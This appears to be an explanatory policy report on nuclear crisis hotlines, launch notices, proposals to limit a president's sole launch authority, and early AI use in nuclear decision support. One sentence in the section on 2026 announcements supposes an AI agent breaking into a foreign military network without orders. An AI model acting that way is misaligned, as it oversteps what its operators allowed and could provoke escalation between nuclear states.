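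### The threat that did not use the hotline

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Moscow and Washington again backed opposite sides. On October 23, the Soviet leader, Brezhnev, sent Nixon a hotline message accusing Israel of breaking a cease-fire and hinting that Washington had allowed it (*Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*). It arrived at 12:36 p.m., and Nixon replied at 1:10.

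Brezhnev sent a more dangerous message the next evening through his ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, rather than over the hotline. Dobrynin dictated it by telephone to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger just before 10 p.m. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev proposed sending a joint Soviet and American force to Egypt. If Washington refused, he wrote, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

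At 11:41 p.m., less than two hours later, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered American forces to a higher state of nuclear alert. The written reply reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m. According to Burr (2003), in *The October War and U.S. Policy*, Nixon was absorbed in the Watergate scandal and did not see the letter until the next day. But Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he asked for the meeting that led to the alert.

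Burr cites Victor Israelyan, a former Soviet insider, who said that nobody in the Politburo planned to send troops or expected a military response. Brezhnev had added the threat to pressure the Americans. He may also have been relying on old reports from the front, since he thought Israel was still advancing while American officials believed the fighting had mostly died down.

The Americans had enough time to ask Moscow a question that might have cleared this up, but Kissinger wanted to shock Soviet leaders into backing down. A hotline can't give leaders more time to decide if they would rather pressure the other side than ask it for information.

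### How much time does a hotline add?

A hotline can add decision time by letting a leader check an ambiguous event before responding. It can also make waiting less risky, because a leader who expects an explanation within the hour has less reason to assume the worst.

| Exchange | Channel | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, October 1962 | Diplomatic channels | Many hours |
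| Kosygin's message and Johnson's reply, June 6, 1967 | Hotline | About five hours |
| Six messages on June 10, 1967 | Hotline | A little over three hours altogether |
| Brezhnev's message and Nixon's reply, October 23, 1973 | Hotline | 34 minutes |
| Brezhnev's threat and the American reply, October 24–25, 1973 | Soviet embassy | About 7 hours 40 minutes |

Even the 34-minute exchange took longer than a missile needs to fly from Russia to the United States. Today's equipment is faster. The two governments have since added satellite links, fax and then email, and The Moscow Times (2013) reports that the line now has a voice connection. But someone would still have to find the other leader, bring in an interpreter and get a believable answer while officers were asking the president for a decision.

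The answer might not be worth much either. A government that had launched by surprise would probably deny it, just as an innocent one would. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, shows how far a reply should change a leader's mind:

odds of an attack after the reply = odds before it × P(reply | attack) ÷ P(reply | no attack)

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that a single missile on the radar is an attack. If an innocent government would deny an attack 95% of the time and a guilty one 80% of the time, a denial lowers the chance only to about 46%. But if the leader has a notice, filed the day before, that matches the missile's launch site and course, and 95% of innocent launches but only 1% of attacks come with such a notice, the chance falls to about 1%. A notice of one test could not account for 200 missiles.

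A confession could also be informative, because a government that admitted it had fired one missile by accident, and said where the missile was going, would give something up by telling the truth. The victim would still have to decide whether the confession was a trick to delay retaliation. A president who planned to ride out the attack would have time to consider it, but one who wanted to launch the silo missiles before they were hit would lose them by waiting if the confession was false.

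The trust between leaders may matter more than the speed of the line. Simon and Simon (2020) observe that ordinary diplomatic communications had become as fast as the hotline by the late 1960s, yet leaders kept using it. They argue that a leader who uses the hotline invites the other to set aside their usual distrust during the crisis. This could explain why Moscow took Johnson's complaint about the carriers more seriously than the same complaint from diplomats. But Kosygin also used the hotline to send his ultimatum of June 10. The article studies only two crises, both of which ended peacefully, so it can't show how much the hotline helped.

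If an AI advisor forecast an attack, a leader would have another reason to use the hotline, because the rival's answer would be evidence from outside the AI system. The leader would have to avoid relying on the same system to interpret that answer.

### The notice that did not reach the radar crew

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a fast, multistage rocket rising from the Norwegian Sea area, where American submarines might patrol. It somewhat resembled a submarine-launched missile, and a single missile could have been the start of an attack meant to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion.

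The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who opened his nuclear briefcase. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes until they could tell it was not heading for Russia. It came down in the Arctic Ocean near Spitsbergen, as the scientists had planned.

Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew. It may have been treated as routine paperwork about a scientific experiment. The rocket was also much larger than the ones Norway usually launched.

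Analysts disagree about how close Russia came to firing. Bailey and Barish took the episode as a sign that the warning system worked, and the relaxed state of relations with Washington probably helped. Still, Russian leaders spent several anxious minutes assessing a launch that Norway had already told their government about, because the notice had not reached the radar operators. Launch notices need to reach those operators as well as the government.

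### Launch notices and the center that nobody built

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to warn each other about some missile launches. A 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice before either country test-fired a long-range missile from land or a submarine. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land. It goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988 and handle routine notices so that the leaders' line stays free for emergencies.

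The 1988 agreement covered long-range ballistic missiles, not research rockets like the one launched from Norway. In 1998 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to share warning data, and in June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a plan for a joint center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would have compared launch data from each country's sensors. A related agreement that December would have extended notices to space launches.

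The center never opened. The governments argued over taxes and liability for construction accidents, and then relations got worse. They had already tried a temporary version in Colorado around New Year 2000, where Russian officers worked beside Americans in case the change of date caused computers to produce false warnings. The officers saw real launches during those weeks, including short-range missiles that Russia fired in Chechnya, and nothing went wrong. The trial was useful, but relations were much better then than they would be in a crisis.

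A joint center could have helped with a false alarm like the one in 1983, when Petrov had data from only one kind of sensor. An American officer there could have shown his Russian colleagues that American satellites had detected no launch. They might have doubted him, because a country planning an attack would control what its officers showed. Each government would also have had to reveal something about what its sensors could and couldn't detect.

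Launch notices have held up better than the plan for a center. When Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, it notified Washington shortly beforehand. The Kremlin said the message went out automatically, thirty minutes before launch. That was enough time for American officers to learn that the missile they were about to see was not aimed at the United States, if they believed the notice. China also gave Washington some warning of its missile test over the Pacific in September 2024.

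Launch notices barely weaken deterrence. The main danger is that a government might disguise an attack as a test, but its notice would have to closely match what the other side's radars detected.

### Answered and unanswered calls

India and Pakistan have a hotline between their directors of military operations, which they used to end four days of fighting in May 2025. India's foreign ministry said Pakistan asked for a call at 12:37 p.m. Indian time on May 10 but had technical trouble connecting. The two generals spoke at 3:35 p.m. and agreed to stop firing from 5 p.m.

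The hotline let the two commanders agree on a time for the cease-fire and pass it to their troops, which leaders could not have done with public statements alone. The hotline did not produce the cease-fire by itself. American officials had been calling both governments, and India and Pakistan still disagree about how much that mattered. An Indian general also said that Pakistan had rebuffed his attempt to talk after India's first strikes on May 7.

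India and Pakistan had made much worse use of their hotlines in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. India did not publicly explain the accident for two days, and Pakistan complained that India should have called at once. Their agreement on missile notices covers only ballistic missile tests, so it would not have applied to this cruise missile even if the launch had been deliberate. Pakistan chose not to retaliate. The missile carried no warhead, and the outcome might have been different if it had hit a crowded building.

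China has often left American calls unanswered. The two countries set up a line between their leaders in 1998. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the Americans to land at a Chinese base. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials, and China held the crew for 11 days. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak with his Chinese counterpart.

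China may have had several reasons for not answering. Its leaders tend to reach a collective position before anyone talks to foreigners, and refusing a call is a way to show anger. Chinese officials have also argued that crisis lines, like seat belts for a speeding driver, would encourage American planes and ships to keep operating close to China. This is a drawback if the line makes either side more willing to take risks. But without a working line, leaders would have to guess what the other side was doing after a collision.

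Neither incident came close to nuclear war. In a nuclear crisis an unanswered call would be much more frightening, because the caller would not know whether the other leader was angry, waiting for a committee, cut off by a technical fault or preparing to attack. A leader whose calls had often gone unanswered before might be slower to assume an attack.

North Korea has also used silence as a signal. It stopped answering South Korea's calls in February 2016, after South Korea closed a jointly run industrial park, and did not pick up again until January 2018. Governments can treat an unanswered call as a sign of equipment failure only if both sides keep answering during ordinary disputes.

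### False messages

A leader can also use a hotline to lie or threaten, and one planning an attack could use it to keep a rival talking. Miller quotes Kissinger's recollection that during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, he and an aide sent Moscow a hotline message "to keep up the pressure". The message was ordinary bargaining, which the hotline was not meant for.

An impostor might do more damage than a dishonest leader. During the Mumbai terrorist attacks of November 2008, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister reportedly threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The caller did not use a cloned voice, but AI can now imitate a particular person convincingly, which makes an unexpected call on an ordinary telephone even harder to trust. A dedicated encrypted line is safer because a forger would have to break into it. The traditional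 preference for text on hotlines also helps, since staff can check a written message before a leader reacts to it.

Hackers can cause alarm without reaching a leader. On November 1, 2026, someone broke into Ukraine's emergency alert app and warned people in Kyiv of an imminent nuclear strike, according to nuclear-news' *Hackers send fake nuclear threat alert to Ukraine emergency app* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Residents Horrified as Hackers Seize Control of Emergency Alert System*, reports that false warnings reached Russians too. The English versions of the Kyiv messages had spelling mistakes, and such a crude forgery is unlikely to fool a military command. A more convincing one, timed to coincide with a real missile launch, could leave both governments needing to talk quickly.

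The Washington–Moscow hotline could itself fail. Miller cites a Harvard group that warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". Leaders might then lose it when they most needed it to stop a war. IEEE-USA InSight reports that people also cut the original cable by accident a few times.

### *Lost Signals* and CATALINK

*Lost Signals* (Murphy, 2026), a November study from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines the threat that new technologies pose to crisis communications and whether leaders can still trust hotlines when they need them most. It recommends political and technical changes. The institute had already argued in *Securing the Signal* (2025) that crisis channels were becoming easier to manipulate politically and exploit technically. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*, its account of a workshop in Geneva, adds that existing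 hotlines between pairs of countries were not designed with new technologies in mind.

The institute's main technical proposal is CATALINK, which it calls a last-resort system for many countries instead of two. Leaders would exchange short, secure messages on simple devices. The network would have several routes, so losing one cable or satellite would not cut them off. The designers favor open-source technology, which would let rival governments inspect the equipment for backdoors before relying on it.

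CATALINK is still only a design. Its most useful feature may be that it could connect more than two leaders. If China detected missiles while the United States and Russia were fighting, for example, its leaders would need to hear from both. But a government that ignores its present hotline could ignore CATALINK too, and better equipment would not have made Kissinger ask Brezhnev what he meant. Regular practice among the people who would have to answer seems at least as important as new devices and much cheaper.

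Egilsson's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006) argues that governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige instead of their usefulness in a crisis. One fair way to judge a new hotline is by whether anyone has answered it during a dispute.

### The announcements of 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an AI agent broke into a foreign military network without orders and the victim mistook the intrusion for the start of an attack, the government responsible could use the channel to explain what had happened and what it was doing to stop the agent. It would first have to know that the agent was its own and be willing to admit it. The channel also needs someone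 in Beijing who is allowed to answer before the leadership has agreed on a position.

On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but set out no steps for reducing the risks, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Earlier talks give little reason for confidence. China and the United States held one meeting on nuclear issues in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States broke off its talks with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It is a hopeful sign, however, that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals.

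Kommersant's *Кушнер назвал необходимыми горячие линии между Россией и НАТО* (2026) reports that Jared Kushner, a US envoy, called later that month for emergency hotlines connecting Russia with NATO and European countries after the war in Ukraine. A Russian deputy foreign minister had said in February that military hotlines with NATO already existed and that nobody had closed them.

A launch-notice agreement among the United States, Russia and China would be a sensible first step for the new dialogue. The United States and Russia have had one since 1988, and Russia and China signed their own in 2009, but the United States and China had no equivalent agreement when China tested its missile in 2024. A three-way agreement would not require any country to give up a weapon or take one off alert. As China moves toward launching on warning, its radar crews will have more reason to want advance notice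 of American tests.

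## Requiring the leader to consult or obtain consent

Some proposals would require a leader to hear from others in their own government before using nuclear weapons. A consultation rule would require only that the leader listen to them, while a concurrence rule would also require their consent.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist, told the Senate in 2017 that a launch decision could begin in two ways. In a missile attack, "the military wakes up the president," and in a first strike, "the president wakes up the military." Singh (2018) points out in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* that the argument over reform is mostly about first strikes, when there is usually time to involve others.

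### Why nobody can veto an American order

Before a first strike, a president would normally talk to the secretaries of defense and state, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the national security adviser and the senior commanders. Blair expected detailed planning and regular briefings in a slow crisis. But the president can also call them all together in the middle of the night, and can take advice from any or none of them.

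The president does not need the defense secretary's approval for the order, although many people believe otherwise. The law places the secretary between the president and the commanders, but it also lets the president change that arrangement. William Perry, a former defense secretary, confirmed that a determined president could bypass the secretary, according to *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein 2019), a historian's comparison of how nuclear states decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

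Staff in the Pentagon's war room listen to the president's conference and start preparing the order before the conversation ends. They send the finished order directly to the launch crews and, at the same time, to the head of Strategic Command, who could try to cancel it. Blair thought the cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late. If submarine crews received an order with no earlier rise in alert, they would surface to confirm that it was real, but they would not assess whether it was wise.

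No statute gives the U.S. president sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein traces this authority to August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when President Truman forbade any more atomic bombings without his explicit approval. The government formalized the rule in 1948. Truman's officials assumed that generals would be more eager to use the bomb than a president would be, so they saw one civilian's control as a safeguard.

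Officers must refuse illegal orders, and in 2017 the head of Strategic Command and one of his predecessors both offered this as reassurance. Blair was not reassured, because military lawyers have already approved the prepared strike plans and neither general spoke of refusing an order that was legal but terrible. Officers also learn early that questions are unwelcome. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. Wellerstein asks why the government doesn't formally give someone in the military the power to stop a bad order if people are counting on that to happen.

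As the Watergate scandal threatened Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly tried to improvise a veto by telling the Joint Chiefs that any emergency order from Nixon should go through him or Henry Kissinger first. Schlesinger had no legal authority to interfere, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* points out, and nobody knows what the officers would have done if Nixon had given such an order.

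### Shared control in other countries

In Russia, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase for authorizing a nuclear strike. Analysts believe a launch needs authorization from at least two of the three. Outsiders don't know whether the president has to be one of them. If the other two can authorize a launch on their own, the rule may do more to keep Russia able to retaliate after losing its president than to stop a president from making a mistake.

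Wellerstein describes several other arrangements, mostly from secondary sources:

| Country | Who apparently has to agree | Main weakness or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Two of the three briefcase holders | The president's consent may not be essential |
| France | The president and the head of the president's military staff, who each hold half the codes | The officer may be expected to supply the codes without judging the order |
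| Israel | The prime minister and the defense minister, or another minister if one person holds both jobs | Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons |
| China | The heads of two civilian committees | Xi Jinping heads both |
| Britain | The prime minister alone | The military is not supposed to have any discretion |

Experts classify some of these systems differently. Singh puts France among the most centralized, even though an officer holds half the codes. Wellerstein describes fewer people having a say in China's system than Cunningham does.

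There is no public evidence that a second person in any of these countries has ever delayed or stopped an order. But Russia apparently accepts a rule that requires two people even though American missiles could reach it within half an hour, which makes it harder to argue that requiring a second person would always ruin deterrence.

### Four ways to add people to the decision

**Consultation only.** Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, proposed a consultation rule in 2019 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit they lead. Long before a crisis, lawyers from several departments would review every prepared strike option, and the defense secretary would approve it. In a crisis, the president would still decide alone, but only after discussing the choice with the secretaries of defense and state, the attorney general and the senior commanders. When possible,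 the president would also first consult the Republican and Democratic leaders of both houses of Congress.

After a warning of attack, the rule would apply only if there was time. Moniz and Nunn would let the size of the reported attack influence how long the president spends consulting. This is sensible because a small attack gives the president little reason to hurry.

**Consent of the defense secretary and attorney general.** Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, professors at Columbia University, propose that an order for nuclear first use be valid only if the defense secretary confirms that it came from the president and the attorney general certifies that it is legal. The defense secretary's check would also guard against a hacker faking an order.

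The legal check might take minutes for a plan that lawyers had already reviewed and hours for a new one. Blair considered this proposal one of the strongest but warned that the check would be a rubber stamp unless officials agreed on firm guidelines in advance. Jonas and McWhorter (2021), in *Nuclear Launch Authority*, object that attorneys general have no day-to-day involvement in military affairs. They would require the vice president's consent instead, along with the defense secretary's, and would make the secretary obtain and share legal advice.

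**Consent of two people in the line of succession.** The Union of Concerned Scientists would normally give a veto to the vice president and the speaker of the House:

1. The president chooses a strike and calls the war room, which checks the president's identity.
2. The war room contacts the two officials. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) already tracks everyone in the line of succession and can reach them at any time.
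3. Each official says yes or no. They could refuse because the strike was illegal, because the president seemed unfit, or because they thought it unwise.
4. The war room sends the order only if both agree.

The president can fire an attorney general but not a vice president or a speaker. Unlike most proposals, this one also covers retaliation and launching on warning. If FEMA could not quickly reach two officials after a nuclear attack, one would be enough. If it could reach nobody, the president could act alone.

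The calls might take only a few minutes, but in a missile attack the president may have six minutes or less. In a two-minute call, the two officials would learn very little about the warning. The plan also does not define "quickly". A short limit would often return the decision to the president alone, while a long one might use up the time available to launch the silo missiles.

A bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would bar a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The president would have to ask Congress, and both houses would have to debate and vote before the order could go out. That would probably take days or weeks, if Congress approved the request at all. Congress moved faster the day after Pearl Harbor, when it declared war on Japan within about an hour of President Roosevelt's speech, but it was responding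 to an attack that had already happened. Wellerstein doubts Congress would ever approve a first strike, and calls such bills "No First Use wolves packaged in sheep's clothing".

Nobody has tried any of these plans, so the delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Plan | Likely delay | Does it apply after a warning of attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation (Moniz and Nunn) | Minutes to a day, depending on how much the president wants to hear | Only when time allows |
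| Defense secretary and attorney general (Betts and Waxman) | Minutes for a reviewed plan, hours for a new one | No |
| Vice president and defense secretary (Jonas and McWhorter) | Minutes to hours | No |
| Two officials in the line of succession (Union of Concerned Scientists) | A few minutes | Yes, unless nobody can reach them |
| Vote of Congress (Markey and Lieu) | A day at the very least, probably much longer | Unclear in the current bill |

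Most of these plans depend on who used nuclear weapons first, which is a poor guide to how much time the president has. If an adversary had already used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, the president could have hours or days to respond, but a rule limited to first use would no longer apply. Wellerstein raises a similar problem with a nuclear terrorist attack, or a small state's single missile that fails in midair. Moniz and Nunn's consultation rule handles these cases better because it depends on the time available.

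### What the delay might cost

In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, Whitlark (2019) argues that it should not. She argues that one person can act faster and more secretly than the 535 members of Congress, and that extra steps complicate the system and give it more ways to fail. She also warns that if Congress held up a launch the president had ordered, adversaries might doubt that the United States was ready to fight and try to take advantage. Allies who rely on American protection might share that doubt and reconsider building their own nuclear weapons. She thinks that even adding the defense secretary and attorney general could cause an unwise delay, and that their departments already contribute to the planning.

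Supporters usually reply that most plans exempt retaliation. If an enemy attacked the United States with nuclear weapons, the president would have the same powers as today, so the threat that matters most to deterrence would remain intact.

This answers the objection about speed better than the one about allies. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, partly to deter a conventional invasion of an ally. Dumbacher reports that non-nuclear allies want the United States to remain committed to using nuclear weapons against an adversary that inflicts extreme damage. Singh similarly argues that the real problem with restricting first use is deadlock, not delay. An enemy might invade hoping that Washington could not agree on a response.

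How much a consent requirement weakens deterrence depends on who holds the veto. The vice president and defense secretary belong to the president's own administration, and an enemy would take an enormous risk by betting that one of them would refuse. Betting on a divided Congress would be safer, so requiring a congressional vote would weaken deterrence much more.

An enemy could also try to block a launch by killing or cutting off someone whose consent was necessary. Wellerstein suggests letting the consent rule lapse in that case. Jonas and McWhorter would instead name substitutes. If time was short and nobody could reach the vice president or defense secretary, the deputy defense secretary and the secretary of state would decide together. Substitutes are better for a first strike because they would prevent a president from acting alone just by choosing a moment when the vice president was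 out of contact.

The exemptions create a loophole as well. Moniz and Nunn also want Congress to require its own authorization for first use, except against an attack that has begun or is "imminent". If the president alone decides whether an attack is imminent, a mistaken intelligence report or an AI advisor's forecast could remove the need for authorization, even though other people should have time to question such a forecast.

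### How much protection does another person add?

Strategists use the term "always/never dilemma" for the difficulty of ensuring that nuclear weapons always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. Involving more people in the decision reduces the risk of a mistaken launch, but it also makes it less certain that a justified order will be carried out.

Suppose each person has a two-thirds chance of approving a mistaken launch, about the share of players who launched in Weiner and Kütt's simulation, and a 95% chance of approving a justified one, an invented figure. If n people decide independently, the chance that all of them approve is the individual probability raised to the power n.

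| People who must agree | Chance they approve a mistaken launch | Chance they approve a justified launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 95% |
| 2 | 44% | 90% |
| 3 | 30% | 86% |

A president who thinks a refusal was wrong can ask again an hour later, as long as submarines can still carry out the strike, but nobody can take back a launch. The loss in the last column is therefore less permanent than the gain in the middle one.

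But the officials would not be independent. They would hear the same briefing from the same general, possibly with the same AI-generated assessment. If all three people always reached the same conclusion, the chance of approving a mistaken launch would be 67%, the same as with one person. An official with a separate staff and a few hours to check the evidence would add much more protection than two officials who joined the call at the last minute.

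### Syria in 2013

No leader has had to get consent for a nuclear strike, so the best evidence about what such a rule might do comes from conventional war. On August 21, 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. A year earlier President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line", and the United States, Britain and France prepared a limited strike to punish the Syrian government.

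Prime Minister David Cameron called Parliament back from its summer break. British law did not require a vote, but Parliament had voted before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and many members felt the government had misled them about the intelligence. To win over doubters, Cameron promised a second vote before British forces took part in any strike. On August 29 the House of Commons rejected even this weaker motion, by 285 votes to 272. Cameron said at once that he would respect the result, and Britain took no part in the strike.

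Obama had been expected to strike within days. On August 31 he announced he would ask Congress first, although he believed he had the authority to act without it. He could wait because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had told him the strike would work just as well "tomorrow, or next week, or one month from now".

A Senate committee approved the use of force against Syria by 10 votes to 7, but support in the House looked weak. On September 9 Secretary of State John Kerry said that Syria could avoid a strike by handing over its chemical weapons, and Russia quickly took up the idea. Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote. On September 14, two weeks after Obama's announcement, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove the weapons. About 1,300 metric tons of chemicals had left Syria by the following summer.

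Consultation changed the decision in Britain, but in the United States it mainly delayed the decision, and the extra two weeks allowed a different outcome that nobody had planned. Congress never held a full vote on the strike. The outcome was also incomplete, since the Syrian government kept some of its chemical weapons and used sarin again in April 2017.

People still disagree about how much the decision hurt American credibility. Leon Panetta, who had left as Obama's defense secretary that February, later called it a blow to that credibility. Critics often point out that Russia seized Crimea only six months afterward. Defenders answer that the threat of force removed far more chemical weapons than a few days of bombing would have, and that Syria would not have given them up if it had thought the threat was empty.

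The link between Obama's 2013 decision to consult Congress about striking Syria and Russia's seizure of Crimea is weak, because Russia acted after Ukraine's pro-Russian president fled, which gave it a strong separate motive. The effect on allies is more plausible, since French forces were ready to strike when Obama changed course. Much of the damage probably occurred because Obama drew the red line and prepared to strike before he consulted Congress, which made the consultation look like a retreat. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy let his advisers argue in secret before he made his threat.

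The case is also an imperfect guide to nuclear decisions. Syria could do little to harm the United States while Congress debated. Jonas and McWhorter warn that if news leaked that American leaders were considering a nuclear strike, the target would probably attack first. Consultation before a nuclear strike would therefore have to be secret and involve far fewer people than Parliament or Congress.

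### Deliberation or formality

Obama and Cameron both wanted their legislatures' support, but consultation is much less useful with a leader who has already decided. In 1962, for example, Kennedy briefed congressional leaders too late for their objections to matter. Jonas and McWhorter add that nobody has defined what counts as consultation, so a president could satisfy a vague rule with a one-minute phone call.

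A right to refuse is stronger than a right to be consulted, but a president may be able to replace the person who refuses. On October 20, 1973, four days before the nuclear alert over the Middle East, Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order the same evening. A president determined to use nuclear weapons might get around Betts and Waxman's rule by replacing officials in the same way. Doing so would still take hours, and the resignations would warn other officials that something was wrong.

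The 2026 war with Iran is a more recent test of what happens when a president and Congress disagree. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days if Congress has not authorized them. The United States began striking Iran on February 28. On May 1, PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reported the president's argument that hostilities had "terminated". In June, both chambers voted for the first time to end the conflict, as Murray reported in *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran* (2026). Trump did not sign the resolution, which lacked the force of law, and attacks resumed in July. According to *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution* (2026), from the office of Rep. Larson, a Democratic opponent of the war, Trump claimed that the new attacks were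 a new conflict with a new 60-day limit.

Congress had months to debate Iran, but a nuclear strike could be over before anyone filed a lawsuit. A consent rule for nuclear strikes is therefore more likely to work if it is part of the launch procedure. Under the Union of Concerned Scientists' plan, for example, the war room would not send the order until two more people had confirmed it.

Whitlark prefers consultation in peacetime. She would have defense and legal officials discuss possible uses of force with congressional leaders, and would have presidents study nuclear history and practice making decisions. She admits that politicians may avoid exercises in which a poor performance could leak. Practice would not lengthen the warning time before a missile strike, but a president who already knew the options would spend less of that time learning them.

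### The bills in Congress

For more than fifty years, members of Congress have tried to restrict the first use of nuclear weapons. In 1972, the Senate rejected William Fulbright's amendment by 68 votes to 10. Markey and Lieu's bill never got out of committee in the 2017–2018 Congress, and they have reintroduced it since.

The 2019 version of Markey's bill applied unless the president determined that an enemy had "first launched a nuclear strike", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Sen Markey, Rep. Lieu Reintroduce Bill to Require Congressional Approval* (2019). Missiles in the air would have met that condition. The current version, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, applies unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have both confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike".

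If "strike" means that warheads have landed, the bill would prohibit the president from launching on warning without a vote of Congress. That would give a president far more time after an alarm than any of the other plans, although the bill's supporters mostly present it as a limit on starting wars. Read literally, the bill would also treat retaliation as first use if an attack had killed the defense secretary or the chairman before they could confirm it. Congress could fix both problems by naming substitutes for these officials and stating whether missiles in flight count as a strike.

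Representative Scott Peters's *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* would require only that the defense secretary certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal. The certificate could be up to seven days old, and the leaders would have no vote. The bill makes exceptions for a nuclear attack, a declared war and launching on warning, according to the Office of Rep. Vasquez, a supporter. It would therefore add no time during a missile alarm. When certification was required, the secretary could complete it minutes before a strike. In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person* (2026), Peters concedes that some critics will find his bill too restrictive and others too weak, and calls both objections valid.

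Both bills forbid the government to spend money on a prohibited strike. Singh thinks Congress can clearly refuse to buy a weapon, but that it is much less certain Congress can tell a president how to use one it has bought. The drafters of the Constitution dropped an earlier clause that had let Congress direct military operations. The bills' supporters answer that a nuclear first strike would start a war, and that the Constitution leaves that decision to Congress. Singh would avoid the dispute by requiring consent only from officials within the executive branch.

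Neither bill has come close to passing. Peters's bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's legislation-tracking page *H.R. 3564 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. The site's pages on Markey's bill and Lieu's House version showed the same status in June. All three will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it acts first. The annual defense bill might be a better route, and Peters originally filed his proposal as an amendment to the fiscal 2025 version. But Salem (2026) reported in July, in *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*, that the House had passed the fiscal 2027 defense bill by only 216 votes to 212. With a margin that small, a proposal supported mostly by Democrats would be hard to add.

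The public is more sympathetic to such a requirement. Dumbacher cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. The Iran war has renewed the argument. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in May that the war had increased the risk of an unwise nuclear decision.

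A president could adopt a concurrence rule without Congress by ordering the war room to wait for the vice president's confirmation. That president or a later one could cancel the rule, but canceling it during a crisis would at least alert the officers who were about to send the launch order.

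## AI advisors in the decision window, and rules proposed for them

A second person's consent adds little protection if neither person has time to question the AI-generated assessment. So far, governments have made rules about who makes the decision but not about how long that person gets to examine the advice.

### What is publicly known in late 2026

Governments have revealed more about AI in missile warning than about AI that advises leaders. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. AI could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known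 missiles, or detect a malfunctioning sensor.

More than 60 specialists met in Washington in February 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they noted that AI was already used in some parts of the nuclear command system. They had little concern about using AI for research, but thought that using it to support leaders' decisions could be extremely risky.

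Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, cites a 2018 RAND study's suggestion that an AI might be able to act as an adviser by 2040. Conventional forces have adopted AI faster. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe reported tests of systems that predict an adversary's attacks, and agreements in late 2024 that made models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI available for American defense work. During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI to analyze intelligence and identify possible targets.

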